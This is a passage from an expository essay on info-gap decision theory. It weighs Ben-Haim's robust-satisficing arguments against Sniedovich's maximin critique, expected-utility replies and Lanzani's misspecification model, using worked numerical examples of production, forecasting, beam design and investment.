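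Ben-Haim's reply, in effect, is that planners need to hear it anyway. The handbook chapter says that a designer cannot "sign-off" on the performance that the model predicts for the optimum. The paper on the two balls makes the same point about a common engineering calculation. Suppose engineers need a compression of 22.6 micrometres. The formula relating load to compression gives 1,000 newtons, but that load will be too small if the metal is any stiffer than estimated. To allow for metal up to 20% stiffer, they need 1,200 newtons. Ben-Haim therefore warns against using the formula directly to choose a load.

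Sniedovich seems to be right about the mathematics. The theorem follows from the definition of robustness in a few lines, and anyone who thinks of robustness as a distance to failure will find it obvious. But it can still correct a mistake that planners could easily make, which is to treat a best estimate as a commitment. The two positions are compatible, because Sniedovich is attacking a claim about which option to choose and Ben-Haim's best reply is about which figure to promise. Sniedovich notes that someone can choose the option with the maximum predicted reward without expecting to receive that reward. The producer can follow Ben-Haim's advice in full by making 10 units and promising the bank 30.

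The advice is also weaker than "zero robustness" suggests because, as Ben-Haim concedes, the shortfall may be slight. At a price of 9.99, the producer earns 49.90 instead of 50, which matters only if earning 49.90 has some bad consequence. For the forecaster with the squared penalty, an error of 0.1 adds a penalty of only 0.01. But a beam breaks if the stress exceeds its limit even slightly. The theorem does not distinguish these cases, since it gives only the point where the robustness curve reaches zero.

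Nor does zero robustness make the predicted result unlikely. If the price is as likely to be above 10 as below it, the producer has at least an even chance of earning 50 or more. Those are poor odds for a promise and perfectly good ones for a best estimate. (Whether the option with the highest prediction tends to disappoint on average is a separate question, which concerns the optimizer's curse.)

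Ben-Haim claims more than his lemma supports when he writes that choosing the optimum is "just wishful thinking" unless one is convinced that the models have no hidden errors. The lemma gives no reason to choose a different option, because it applies to every option. To justify a different choice, one would have to compare the robustness of several options at the same requirement, set below what the model predicts for the best of them.

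## When a nominally inferior option is more robust than the optimum

The producer who makes 10 units and promises only 30 is consistent with both theorems, since neither shows that the optimum is less robust than some other option held to the same requirement. In the introduction to his 2005 chapter, Ben-Haim claims that a performance-maximizing option always has less robustness than some sub-optimal option "when both are evaluated against the same aspiration for performance". This is often true, but it depends on a condition that the chapter's theorem does not include.

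### Margin and sensitivity

Robustness is the margin divided by the sensitivity whenever the guaranteed reward falls in a straight line as the horizon grows, as it does for the producer. With V(q) for the predicted reward of option q and s(q) for its sensitivity, this is

ĥ(q, r_c) = (V(q) − r_c) / s(q)

or zero if that is negative. An option with a lower predicted reward than the optimum has a smaller margin at every requirement. It is more robust only if its sensitivity is smaller by a larger percentage than its margin is.

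Making 10 units has a predicted profit of 50 and a sensitivity of 10, while making 8 units has a predicted profit of 48 and a sensitivity of 8. Robustness is the margin between predicted profit and the requirement, divided by the sensitivity. At a requirement of 45, the margins are 5 and 3, so 10 units is more robust (0.5 against 0.375). At a requirement of 32, the margins are 18 and 16, and 8 units is more robust (2 against 1.8) because its lower sensitivity outweighs its smaller margin. The two robustness curves cross at a requirement of 40, where both outputs have a robustness of 1.

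More generally, any output q below 10 units is more robust than 10 units when the required profit is below 5q. Outputs above 10 units have a lower predicted profit and a higher sensitivity, so they are never more robust than 10 units.

In *Info-Gap Economics*, Ben-Haim (2008) analyzes economic policy using a linear model with uncertain coefficients, where errors can go equally far in both directions. He proves that the robustness curves of two policies cross if and only if the policy with the better predicted result is also more sensitive to errors. Whether they cross can therefore depend on which kind of failure matters. Suppose policy A has a lower predicted output gap than policy B and is more sensitive to errors. If the danger is an output gap that is too high, A has the better prediction, so the curves cross. If the danger is an output gap that is too low, B has the better prediction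 and is less sensitive, so B is more robust at every requirement it can meet.

Ben-Haim adds that the robustness curves of very different policies can cross, so a small change in the requirement can lead a robust satisficer to switch from one to the other.

### A small step away from the optimum

If the options vary smoothly and the optimum is not at the edge of the available range, there is usually a more robust option close to it. The predicted reward is flat at the optimum, so a small step away barely lowers it. The sensitivity usually isn't flat there, so the same step can reduce it noticeably. If the producer makes 9.9 units instead of 10, the predicted profit falls by 0.005, or 0.01%, while the sensitivity falls by 1%. At a requirement of 32, the robustness rises from 1.8 to about 1.82.

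To see this in general, differentiate the robustness formula with respect to q at the nominal optimum q*. The term containing the slope of V vanishes, which leaves

dĥ/dq = −(V(q*) − r_c) · s′(q*) / s(q*)²

For any requirement below the optimum's predicted reward, V(q*) − r_c is positive, so the derivative is zero only if the sensitivity is also flat at the optimum, with s′(q*) = 0. Otherwise, a small enough step in the direction that lowers the sensitivity increases the robustness. When an option consists of several quantities, such a step exists if the sensitivity changes with at least one of them at the optimum.

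Each further step away from the optimum lowers the producer's predicted reward by more than the last. The robustness peaks where one more step would reduce the margin and the sensitivity by the same percentage, which for the producer happens at q = √(2r_c).

| Required profit | Most robust output | Its predicted profit | Its robustness | Robustness of 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
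| 32 | 8 | 48 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 18 | 6 | 42 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 6 | 4.2 |

(At a requirement of 50 every output ties at zero, and the table lists 10 units because only that output earns 50 at the estimated price.)

The most robust output is the one a maximizer would choose if they expected a price of √(2r_c). Requiring a profit of 32 gives the same output as planning for a price of 8, and requiring 18 gives the same output as planning for a price of 6. In this example, robust satisficing is equivalent to maximizing with a more pessimistic price estimate, and the profit requirement determines how pessimistic the estimate is.

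Compared with the optimum, the most robust output q lowers the price the producer needs by (10 − q)²/20, which is a small advantage when the requirement is demanding. At a requirement of 32, producing 8 units instead of 10 lowers that price from 8.2 to 8, so it helps the producer meet the requirement only if the actual price falls between the two. It also earns less than producing 10 units whenever the price is above 9. At a requirement of 8, the most robust output lowers the needed price by more, from 5.8 to 4.

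Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, make a similar argument for decisions based on a sample of data. The method they study chooses the decision with the best average reward under the worst distortion of the sample's probabilities, with a penalty for larger distortions. A parameter δ controls how much distortion the method guards against, and δ = 0 is ordinary maximization on the sample. For small δ, the method nearly maximizes the average reward minus a small multiple of the reward's variance. At δ = 0 the average is at its peak, but the variance usually isn't at its minimum. A slight increase in δ therefore reduces the variance in proportion to δ, but the sample average only in proportion to δ².

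They simulated a portfolio of ten assets, using 50 months of returns. Setting δ to 3 reduced the variance of the investor's utility by 42% and its average by only 0.07%. Their proofs cover only small δ, and in their experiments, further increases in δ brought smaller reductions in variance and larger losses in average utility. Variance also differs from info-gap sensitivity because it depends on the sample for the probabilities of different outcomes.

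The optimum can still be a good choice when another option is more robust. If the price can be off by up to 0.5, making the nominally optimal 10 units guarantees a profit of 45, while the best guarantee from any output is 45.125. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a related bound for systems that move randomly between states in response to a decision maker's actions, when the model of those movements may be wrong. At least one policy that is optimal on the estimated model has a worst-case average reward within a "perturbation scale" of the best available, and the possible model error determines that scale. A decision maker who can tolerate a loss of that size can safely optimize on the estimated model, if they pick a suitable optimal policy. The bound gives no such guarantee for smaller tolerances.

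### Fitting a line and driving a vibrating system

In the 2005 chapter, Ben-Haim gives two examples where he prefers a nominally inferior option. In one, an analyst fits a line through the origin to five measurements, 1.4, 2.6, 5.6, 8.6 and 15.9, taken at steps 1 to 5. The best-fitting slope is 2.50, with a mean squared error of 4.82. The true relationship may include a quadratic term of unknown size and sign. The robustness of a slope is how large that term's coefficient can get, in either direction, before the mean squared error exceeds a chosen limit.

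With an error limit of 5.5, the best-fitting slope, 2.50, has a robustness of 0.033. A slope of 2.65 fits slightly worse, with an error of 5.09, but has a robustness of 0.045. The two slopes are equally robust at a limit of about 5.16, and the best-fitting slope is more robust at stricter limits.

These figures are correct, but they depend on treating upward and downward bends alike. The measurements clearly bend upward, so adding a small positive quadratic term to the best-fitting line improves its fit. A negative term worsens the fit, and this worst case determines the line's robustness. The steeper line is more robust mainly because it tolerates a larger downward bend, but the measurements are evidence against such a bend. If the info-gap model allowed only upward bends, the best-fitting slope would have a robustness of 0.106 and the steeper slope 0.047, reversing the ranking.

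In the other example, an engineer has to push a vibrating system as far as possible with a fixed total effort. If the model is right, the best force is a sine wave at the system's natural frequency. With Ben-Haim's parameter values, its predicted displacement is 1.25, and its robustness is 0.30 when the required displacement is 0.5. A sine wave at 1.2 times the natural frequency has a lower predicted displacement, 1.14, but a higher robustness, 0.44. The chapter reports large gains at frequencies well below the natural one, but its printed formulas do not reproduce them. At a fifth of the natural frequency, the formulas give a robustness of 0.15, half that of the nominal optimum.

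### When the optimum is also the most robust

An exact test exists when guaranteed rewards fall continuously and strictly as the horizon grows, even if they don't fall in a straight line. Suppose the optimum has positive robustness at the requirement r_c. At the horizon equal to that robustness, the optimum guarantees exactly r_c, so another option is more robust at r_c if and only if it guarantees more than r_c at the same horizon. The optimum is therefore the most robust option at every requirement below its predicted reward if and only if no other option has a better guarantee at any horizon.

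The cantilever in Ben-Haim's 2005 chapter passes this test, because a beam's shape affects its robustness only through its predicted maximum stress. The worst load at horizon h is the estimated load increased by h along the whole beam, and stress is proportional to load. The formula for the taper's robustness therefore holds for a beam of any shape, with that beam's predicted maximum stress in place of σ*. The taper has the lowest predicted maximum stress of any beam of its mass, so it is also the most robust of them.

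A beam of the same mass and uniform thickness has four times the taper's predicted maximum stress. If the stress limit is eight times the taper's predicted maximum, the taper can carry eight times the estimated load and the uniform beam only twice. Reducing the predicted stress also reduces the sensitivity, so no beam of the same mass is less sensitive than the taper.

This result depends on the uncertainty sets, which limit the load on each metre of the beam and so exclude loads concentrated at one point. The taper has no thickness at its tip, so a weight hung there would break it. An engineer who expects such weights needs a different info-gap model and a different beam.

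Technion's *Robust-Satisficing Behavior* (2020) compares two lotteries. The first has an estimated 0.51 probability of winning, and the second has a lower and more uncertain estimated probability. The first is more robust at any attainable requirement, so an optimizer and a robust satisficer "agree on the action, but for different reasons". The first can lose more expected utility per unit of error, because its estimated expected utility is higher. Even then, their robustness curves would cross only at a negative requirement, and the prize's utility makes every attainable requirement positive.

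If the optimum is at the edge of the available range, a small step away from it can noticeably reduce the predicted return. In Sniedovich's example of dividing 10 units between options with estimated returns of 6 and 5 per unit, each unit moved from the first option to the second reduces the predicted return by 1. Whether the move increases robustness depends on the required return and the shape of the uncertainty sets.

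If the uncertainty sets are circles centered on the pair of estimated returns, spreading the units reduces the sensitivity from 10, when all the units are in the first option, to about 7.2 when they are split 6 and 4. At a requirement of 30, this split raises the robustness from 3 to 3.6. At requirements above 50, though, putting everything in the first option is the most robust choice, because moving any units reduces the margin by a larger percentage than it reduces the sensitivity.

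If the sets are squares instead, each return can be off by up to h regardless of the other. Every split then loses 10 for each unit of error, so putting everything in the first option is most robust at any requirement below 60. Squares, unlike circles, allow both returns to fall by the full h together. Whether to diversify at a requirement of 30 therefore depends on whether both returns might drop sharply at once.

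When there are only finitely many options, it may not be possible to take a small step away from the optimum. Suppose the producer can make only 10, 8 or 4 units, with predicted profits of 50, 48 and 32. If the requirement is 49, only the output of 10 has positive robustness, because the other two fall short even if the price is exactly 10. More generally, in any finite set of options with a single best one, only the optimum can have positive robustness when the requirement is above the second-best predicted reward, because every other option fails even if the estimate is right. This holds however sensitive the optimum is to errors in the estimate.

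At lower requirements, a less sensitive option may be more robust than the optimum, but only if its lower sensitivity makes up for its lower predicted reward. If the producer must choose between 10 and 4 units, 4 is more robust only at requirements below 20. If the choice is between 10 and 14, the optimum of 10 is more robust at every requirement below 50.

### Forecasting when errors are lopsided

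Ben-Haim's 2009 paper on forecasting gives a theorem about when a forecaster should depart from the best estimate. The system's next state is its current state multiplied by a matrix of coefficients. Past data give an estimate of the matrix, but the true matrix may change. The forecaster wants to keep the error in one forecast quantity within a limit ε_c, and can use a matrix other than the estimated one.

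Suppose that at horizon h, the true value can be up to a(h) above the nominal forecast and up to b(h) below it. The nominal forecast could then be wrong by as much as the larger of a(h) and b(h). If we forecast the midpoint of the range instead, the largest possible error is half the range's width, (a(h) + b(h))/2, which is smaller unless a(h) and b(h) are equal.

The theorem assumes that the last observed state is not zero, that a and b are continuous, and that at least one of them grows without limit. One of them must also be at least as large as the other at every horizon. Under these conditions, for any ε_c above zero, some other matrix is more robust than the estimated one, provided a and b differ at the horizon where their average equals ε_c. If the true value can deviate equally far in both directions, the nominal forecast is always the midpoint, and no other forecast is more robust.

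Suppose a quantity is now 1, its growth factor is estimated at 1, the true factor can only drift upwards from there, and the tolerated error is 0.1. A forecast of 1 stays within the limit until the true factor exceeds 1.1, so its robustness is 0.1. A forecast of 1.1 is off by exactly 0.1 if the factor is still 1, but it stays within the limit until the factor exceeds 1.2, so its robustness is 0.2. A forecast of 1.15 has no robustness, because it misses by more than 0.1 if the estimate is right.

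If the growth factor can fall half as far as it can rise, the most robust forecast is about 1.03, with a robustness of about 0.13. The advantage over the nominal forecast shrinks to a third, and disappears when the error is symmetric. For one-step-ahead forecasts with a and b growing in proportion to h, the robustness can at most double, and only when the error is entirely one-sided.

Ben-Haim reports a larger gain in an example where the estimated growth factor is 1.05 and can drift only upwards. For a tolerated error of 5% of the nominal forecast, he gives a robustness of 0.19 for a forecast factor of 1.2, against 0.05 for the nominal one. But if growth stays at 1.05, a forecast factor of 1.2 is off by about 14%, which exceeds the tolerance, so its robustness is zero by the paper's formula. The most robust factor is about 1.10, with a robustness of 0.10.

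His example for two steps ahead does work. With a tolerated error of 50%, a growth factor of 1.2 has a robustness of 0.34, compared with 0.22 for the nominal factor. He finds a smaller advantage at three steps, 0.57 compared with 0.50, but he also raises the tolerated error to 240%. When the tolerated error is small, the best factor still nearly doubles the robustness for any number of steps ahead.

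In his 2024 slides, Ben-Haim concludes that forecasters "do better if they robust-satisfice". His theorem supports this when they are compared with a forecaster who relies on the historical estimate despite knowing which way the growth factor is likely to drift. But if the growth factor cannot fall below 1 and has some chance of rising above it, its expected value is above 1 whatever the exact probabilities, so a Bayesian would forecast more than 1 too. The Bayesian needs probabilities to decide how much more, whereas the robust satisficer needs only the tolerated error and the info-gap model.

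## Whether the theorems tell against maximizing on a wrong model

Ben-Haim treats the zeroing and trade-off theorems as reasons not to choose whatever scores highest on a model that may be wrong. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The model is wrong, and nobody knows by how much.
2. The reward that the model predicts for its optimum tolerates no error.
3. To gain robustness, an agent has to lower its aspirations.
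4. The agent needs only an adequate reward.
5. The agent should therefore choose the option that stays adequate under the largest error, instead of the one with the highest predicted reward.

Few people would dispute that models are wrong, so whether the theorems count against maximizing on a wrong model depends mostly on what an agent loses by trusting it, and on whether the agent needs only an adequate reward.

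### The case for robust satisficing

Ben-Haim made the general case most fully with the psychologist Barry Schwartz and the physician Clifford Dacso. *What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso 2010) uses the example of a seventeen-year-old choosing between six colleges. The textbook method is to list the features that matter, weight them, score each college on each feature and pick the highest total. But the scores are guesses, and the student may stop caring about field biology. A roommate or a departing professor may matter more than anything on the list. The student could attach probabilities to all of this, but would have no real basis for them.

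Schwartz and colleagues suggest that the student look instead for a college that will be satisfactory even if the estimates are badly wrong. They make the same point about retirement savings. Someone who wants a million dollars can ask which investments would produce that sum under the widest range of conditions, and these may not be the ones with the highest expected return.

Simon recommended satisficing because people cannot do the calculations that maximizing requires. Schwartz and colleagues recommend it because the information needed to maximize does not exist. They therefore present robust satisficing as a standard of rational choice, not a shortcut for people with limited time. As an example, they cite the securities that banks built from subprime mortgages. The sellers rated many of these highly by assuming that defaults were uncorrelated, when nobody knew the correlations.

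This is a good case against false precision, but it does not yet use either theorem, and the theorems add less than Ben-Haim suggests. In *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, Ben-Haim writes that satisficing is more robust than optimizing, and that "minimizing the loss has zero robustness". He applies this to an animal that will die if its energy loss exceeds some critical level. But an animal that tries to minimize its loss also dies only when it passes that level, so the fair comparison is between the two animals' robustness at that level, and the zeroing theorem cannot show which is more robust.

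The claim that gaining robustness requires lowering aspirations has a similar problem. A producer who needs a profit of 32 and switches from making 10 units to 8 raises their robustness from 1.8 to 2 without lowering their aspiration. Their predicted profit falls by 2 instead. Neither theorem guarantees that an agent can make this kind of exchange.

### Missing a prediction and making a worse choice

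Suppose the price is 10 − e instead of the estimated 10. The maximizer's 10 units then earn 50 − 10e, which is 10e less than the predicted 50. The best output at that price would have been 10 − e units, for a profit of (10 − e)²/2. The maximizer's regret, the difference between the two profits, is e²/2.

| True price | Profit from 10 units | Shortfall | Best possible profit | Regret | Profit from 8 units |
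|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 70 | −20 | 72 | 2 | 64 |
| 9.9 | 49 | 1 | 49.005 | 0.005 | 47.2 |
| 9 | 40 | 10 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 8 | 30 | 20 | 32 | 2 | 32 |
| 6 | 10 | 40 | 18 | 8 | 16 |

At a price of 8, the shortfall is 20 but the regret is only 2, because most of the shortfall comes from the fall in the price and no choice of output could have avoided it. Zeroing concerns the shortfall, so it does not show that the producer should have made a different number of units.

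Regret is small here because the reward is flat near its peak. More generally, if the reward is smooth and peaks inside the available range, a small error e shifts the best choice by roughly ae/b and causes a regret of about a²e²/(2b). In these formulas, a is how strongly the error changes the benefit of doing a little more, and b is how sharply the reward curves at its peak. For the producer, a and b are both 1.

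The regret is small only for moderate errors, though. If the price falls to 5, the maximizer earns nothing, while a producer of 5 units would earn 12.5. And in some systems a slight error in the model moves the best choice a long way, as happens with some controllers.

Regret can also occur without a shortfall. Suppose the price is 15 − q/2 for an output of q, but the producer's model treats it as fixed. Each season they plan for the latest price. They settle on 10 units, because 10 units sell at a price of 10, and 10 is the best output at a fixed price of 10. They then earn the predicted profit of 50 every season. Yet making 7.5 units would raise the price to 11.25 and the profit to 56.25, so the producer has a regret of 6.25 and no shortfall. Checking the predicted profit against the actual profit would not reveal the model's error.

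An agent who cares about regret can also put it into the robustness function directly, by setting a limit on regret instead of a minimum profit. If the true price is u, the regret from making q units is (u − q)²/2. When the price can be off by up to h in either direction, the worst regret is (h + |10 − q|)²/2, and the robustness at a regret limit of c is

ĥ = √(2c) − |10 − q|

or zero if that is negative. The nominal optimum of 10 units is the most robust output at every limit above zero. Zeroing still holds for it, since its predicted regret is zero and any error produces some. But with a regret limit of 0.5, 10 units have a robustness of 1, whereas their robustness is only 0.05 if the profit may fall at most 0.5 below the prediction. So the case for making 8 units depends on measuring success by a fixed profit. (It also depends on errors going both ways. If the price could only fall, a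 regret-limiting producer would make slightly fewer than 10 units.)

Some planners do measure robustness by regret. Mogensen and Thorstad's *Tough enough?* (2022) describes Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation. Analysts simulate many possible futures and look for policies that do nearly as well as the best alternative in most of them. In a study of climate policy, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology and a combination of the two. They scored each policy by its regret in 1,611 possible futures, each a different combination of uncertain parameters. The combination could do better than the tax alone when consumers' preferences varied and the technology either became cheaper with scale or spread as people learned about it.

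### Needing only enough

Suppose every price between 6 and 14 is equally likely. Making 10 units earns more than making 8 at any price above 9, and its expected profit is higher, at 50 compared with 48. But 8 units earn at least 32 at any price of 8 or above, while 10 units earn that much only at 8.2 or above, so making 8 raises the chance of earning at least 32 from 72.5% to 75%. A producer who owes 32 and has no use for anything more should make 8 units, but one who values each unit of profit equally should make 10.

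If only the requirement matters, 8 units are at least as good a choice as 10, whatever the probabilities. The price is at least 8 whenever it is at least 8.2, so under any distribution of prices, 8 units are at least as likely to earn 32. Ben-Haim calls results of this kind "proxy theorems", because robustness then stands in for a probability that nobody can calculate. The simplest version requires that the reward depend on one uncertain number and always rise or always fall as that number rises, and that neither the uncertainty sets nor the probabilities depend on the option chosen. Ben-Haim also proves a version for cases where they do depend on it. That version requires a kind of agreement between the info-gap model and the true distribution, which a person who doesn't know the distribution cannot check directly.

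This is probably the strongest support for the argument, and it comes from the producer's need for a profit of 32, not from zeroing. An expected-utility maximizer who counts any profit of 32 or more as a success and anything less as a failure would also choose 8 units, whatever probabilities they gave the prices.

Robustness and the chance of success can rank options differently when errors in different directions make different options fail. Of the two options for the substance with an estimated density of 2, B is more robust on the density scale, but it fails at high densities while A fails at low ones. If high densities are more common, A may be more likely to succeed. Ben-Haim accepts that the two rankings can disagree in general.

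Many decision makers do not have a sharp requirement. Sniedovich complains in his *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* that Schwartz and colleagues offer no method for deciding what is good enough, although a person cannot sensibly set that level without knowing how much robustness they would lose by raising it. Ben-Haim lets people consult the robustness curve first. But someone who revises the requirement after seeing the curve probably cares about profits both above and below the requirement, so the assumption that they need only an adequate reward is false.

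Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why someone who values robustness should satisfice rather than choose the option that does best once robustness counts in its favour. They suggest defending satisficing by analogy with approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable and the candidate with the most marks wins. Each possible price could be treated as a voter who approves of every output that earns at least 32 at that price.

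Info-gap robustness, however, measures the distance from the estimate to the nearest value at which an option fails, rather than counting such votes. An option that fails only for densities between 2.05 and 2.06 has a robustness of 0.05, even if it succeeds at every other density. Sniedovich therefore objects when Schwartz and colleagues describe the robust choice as the one good enough under the widest range of future states. That description fits the producer, who fails only when the price is too low, but not info-gap robustness in general.

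### Replies from expected utility

An expected-utility maximizer can reply, as Sniedovich does on their behalf, that choosing 10 units is not a promise to earn 50.

They can also put their doubts about the model into a prior, a probability distribution over the ways the world might be. For a given output, the producer's profit is linear in the price, so expected profit depends only on the average price. If the average is 10, a producer who maximizes expected profit makes 10 units however widely prices spread around it, so uncertainty alone is no reason for them to be cautious. If they think the price is 10 with probability three quarters and 6 with probability one quarter, the average is 9 and they make 9 units.

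Producers who dislike risk will make fewer units. Suppose the price has a standard deviation of 2, and a producer judges each output by its expected profit minus 1/32 of the variance of that profit. They will make 8 units, as would a robust satisficer who needs a profit of 32. So we can't tell from an output of 8 units which rule a producer follows.

Schwartz and colleagues anticipate this reply. They argue that someone who includes a penalty for variance in their utility has to estimate the variance, and that this estimate may be wrong too. That person should then set an adequate level for the adjusted utility and maximize robustness to errors in the estimates behind it. Schwartz and colleagues deny that this leads to an infinite regress, because the analysis ends once someone has built their best model and worked out its robustness, provided they are willing to judge what they know and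 what they don't.

A Bayesian could stop at a prior on the same terms. The Bayesian has to trust a distribution, and the robust satisficer has to trust an estimate and a family of sets around it. The robust satisficer commits to less, which is an advantage when the evidence is thin. But it's hard to act on the sets without some view of which errors are likely. Schwartz and colleagues argue that if one college has three field biologists and another has one, a student can see that the first is more robust to departures without estimating any probabilities. But if the three were all about to retire and the one had just arrived, the count would be a poor guide. Schwartz and colleagues also describe the student's aim as finding a college that is "likely to be satisfactory". Mogensen and Thorstad raise the worry that a measure of robustness may implicitly be a probability measure, although they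 think there may be an answer to it.

A prior can do real harm when it leaves out the truth. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, the economist Giacomo Lanzani (2025) describes an agent who bets repeatedly on a coin. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong bet loses 1, and staying out pays 0. The agent believes that the probability of heads is either 0.9 or 0.4, with equal probability, but it is actually 0.6. As the flips accumulate, the agent becomes almost certain that the probability is 0.4, because 0.4 fits the data better than 0.9 does. It then bets on tails every time and loses 0.2 per flip on average, although it could have stayed out and lost nothing.

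More data makes this agent more confident in a wrong model. The usual reply is that the prior should have included 0.6, which is easy to arrange with a coin. The counter-reply that the prior can be wrong too has some merit, since an economist modelling inflation cannot list every possibility. This is a reason to be cautious about the model, but it does not show that the agent should set a fixed requirement and choose the option that meets it under the largest error.

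### Robust satisficing as a maximin rule

The maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, chooses the option whose worst result is best. A producer who follows this rule and thinks the price could be anywhere from 8 to 12 will make 8 units, as will a robust satisficer who needs 32. Both act like a maximizer who believes the price will be 8. Someone who accepts the argument against maximizing on a wrong model may therefore end up maximizing on a more pessimistic model that is probably also wrong.

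Schwartz and colleagues call minimax, which is maximin stated for losses, "a kind of cousin" of robust satisficing. Sniedovich replies that maximin is its grandmother. His proof that info-gap's robustness model is a maximin model, in the *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, starts from the general form of maximin, in which a player picks x and then nature picks s from a set S(x) to minimize the player's payoff. For a fixed option, let x be the horizon h, s the unknown u, and S(x) the set U(h, ũ). One payoff that completes the proof is h if the option meets its requirement at u, and zero if it does not.

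For 10 units and a requirement of 30, a player who picks h = 2 gets 2, because every price from 8 to 12 meets the requirement. A player who picks 2.1 gets nothing, because nature can pick a price of 7.9, which is too low. The most the player can secure is 2, which is the robustness. If the player also picks the option, the game yields the robust-satisficing choice.

A 2010 paper on car electronics by Ben-Haim and three engineers claims that min-max differs from info-gap because min-max needs a known worst case. Sniedovich answers that his version of min-max needs only what info-gap needs, the worst value at each h. He seems to be right, and the existence of other maximin models that need more information doesn't refute him. But the payoff in his game is a horizon, not the producer's profit, so his proof doesn't imply that someone who applies maximin to profits will choose the same option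 as a robust satisficer.

Ben-Haim's answer is better here. He accepts that an outside observer can always describe a robust satisficer's choice as a min-max choice at some horizon, and vice versa. He calls this the modeller's equivalence. But the two decision makers can still disagree if they start from different information. Suppose both think the price may be off by 2 and must choose between producing 10 units and 8. The maximin producer picks 8, which guarantees 32 instead of 30. If the other producer needs 45 to survive, they pick 10, which earns 45 at a price of 9.5, while 8 units would need a price of 9.625. If the price can fall to 8, neither output guarantees survival, but 10 units give the better chance.

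The choice between the rules therefore depends on whether someone knows more about how large the error might be or about how much they need. Someone who owes a fixed debt and has little idea where the price will go should probably use the debt as the required outcome. An engineer with good records of past loads but no natural cut-off for performance may be better off fixing the horizon of uncertainty.

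*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* compares info-gap directly with Γ-minimax, without changing the loss function. Γ-minimax considers a set of probability distributions and picks the option with the lowest worst-case expected loss. Let L*(h) be the lowest worst-case loss that any option achieves at horizon h. The two rules pick the same options if the loss limit equals L*(h) and L* starts rising immediately after h. The equivalent conditions for profit hold for the producer. Their best guaranteed profit at horizon h is (10 − h)²/2, which falls steadily and equals 32 at h = 2.

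Each condition matters. Suppose one option's worst loss is h up to a horizon of 1 and h + 3 beyond it, and another option's worst loss is always 1 higher. If the loss limit is 3, both have a robustness of 1, so info-gap rates them equally, although the first is better at every horizon. Now suppose one option loses nothing only up to a horizon of 1, and the other loses nothing only up to a horizon of 2. Γ-minimax at a horizon of 1 rates them equally, but info-gap with a loss limit of zero picks the second. Γ-minimax is the better rule in the first example, and info-gap is better in the second.

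The same paper proves that, if L* keeps rising, every info-gap choice is "maximal", meaning that no other option is better under every distribution in the set. This is a mild standard, as the paper's example of inspectors choosing how many of 250 imported animals to test for disease shows. To keep the expected cost to 3 million, the most robust choice is to test 10 animals, which tolerates an infection probability of up to about 0.0015 per animal. At that horizon, testing any number from 1 to 10 is maximal.

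An option that is uniquely best on the estimate also always passes this test, because every set includes the estimate, and no other option does better there. For a producer who expects a price between 8 and 12, every output from 8 to 12 units is maximal. So the standard permits both robust satisficing and maximizing on the estimate.

### Letting the evidence set the caution

Maximin is cautious however well the model has performed, and expected-utility maximization trusts the model however badly it has performed. Lanzani studies an agent between the two. The agent has several models of how its actions lead to outcomes, and it updates its beliefs about them by Bayes' rule. It judges an action a by averaging the following quantity over its models q, weighted by those beliefs:

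min over p of [ E_p(u) + R(p‖q)/λ ]

Here E_p(u) is the expected reward of the action if outcomes follow the distribution p, and R(p‖q) is the relative entropy, which measures how far p is from the model's distribution q. The minimizing distribution is bad for the agent but not too far from q. The number λ measures the agent's concern for misspecification. When λ is close to zero, the penalty for departing from the model is so large that the agent nearly maximizes expected reward. When λ is large, the agent guards against almost anything that its models allow.

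Lanzani lets λ depend on the evidence. After t rounds, the agent takes the ratio of the data's likelihood under the best model in a much wider class to its likelihood under the agent's own best model. λ is the logarithm of that ratio divided by ct, for some constant c. It shrinks towards zero if one of the agent's models is right, and otherwise settles at a level that reflects how badly the best of them fits.

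For the coin, the average misfit between the true probability of 0.6 and the agent's best model of 0.4 is about 0.081 per flip. By the formula above, the agent prefers staying out to betting on tails once λ exceeds about 0.41, so it stays out if c is below 0.2. It still misses the 0.2 per flip it could make by betting on heads. With c = 1, the concern is too weak to stop the agent from betting on tails, so it keeps losing.

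Lanzani proves that for any decision problem and any small tolerance, some c gives the agent two guarantees, though no single c works for every problem. The first is that its long-run average reward is close to the best it could secure whatever happened. The second is that if one of its models is nearly right, it loses little compared with an agent who had the right model and trusted it. Even that agent can get stuck in some problems, because it never tries the action that would correct its beliefs. In some problems, no rule can give both guarantees if its concern always grows much faster or much more slowly than this one's. Plain expected-utility maximization fails the first guarantee, and permanent maximin fails the second.

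This supports departing from the nominal optimum better than the zeroing theorem does, because it concerns the rewards that the agent earns. The premise is also different, since every model is wrong but Lanzani's agent becomes cautious only to the extent that its models fit the data badly. The agent's behaviour may never settle. A central bank could follow a conservative policy whose effects its models explain well, grow more confident, switch to an aggressive policy whose effects they explain badly, and then return to the conservative one.

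The rule can miss errors that matter. Lanzani applies it to a firm that wrongly believes its output has no effect on the price, like the producer who settled on 10 units when 7.5 would have earned more. The firm's concern that its model is wrong leads it to produce less, which reduces the mistake. But the model correctly predicts the average price at the output the firm has chosen, so it can only fail to explain how much the price varies around that average. If the model also gets that variation right, the firm finds nothing in its data to worry about and keeps overproducing.

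Caution also lowers output even when the producer should make more. If the price rose with output, as 7.5 + q/4, the producer would again settle on 10 units and earn the predicted 50, but the best output would be 15 units, with a profit of 56.25. Making 8 units for safety would reduce profit to 44. Lanzani similarly finds that when buyers overlook the link between a seller's asking price and the value of the goods, concern for misspecification can make their mistake larger.

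## Optimal controllers, bandit algorithms and portfolios under small model error

A slightly wrong price estimate makes the producer miss the predicted profit but causes little regret. In some other problems, a small model error makes the nominal optimum a bad choice. Researchers in finance, control engineering and machine learning have proved such results without info-gap theory. These failures come from corners (where the best choice is all of one thing and none of another), near-ties between options, unstable systems, and learning procedures that explore too little.

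### Corners

Suppose someone has 100 to invest for a year and estimates that one fund will return 5% and another 4.9%. If they care only about the return, they should put all 100 in the first fund. If that fund then returns 4%, they earn 4 instead of the predicted 5. The second fund would have earned 4.9, so their regret is 0.9, almost as much as the shortfall of 1.

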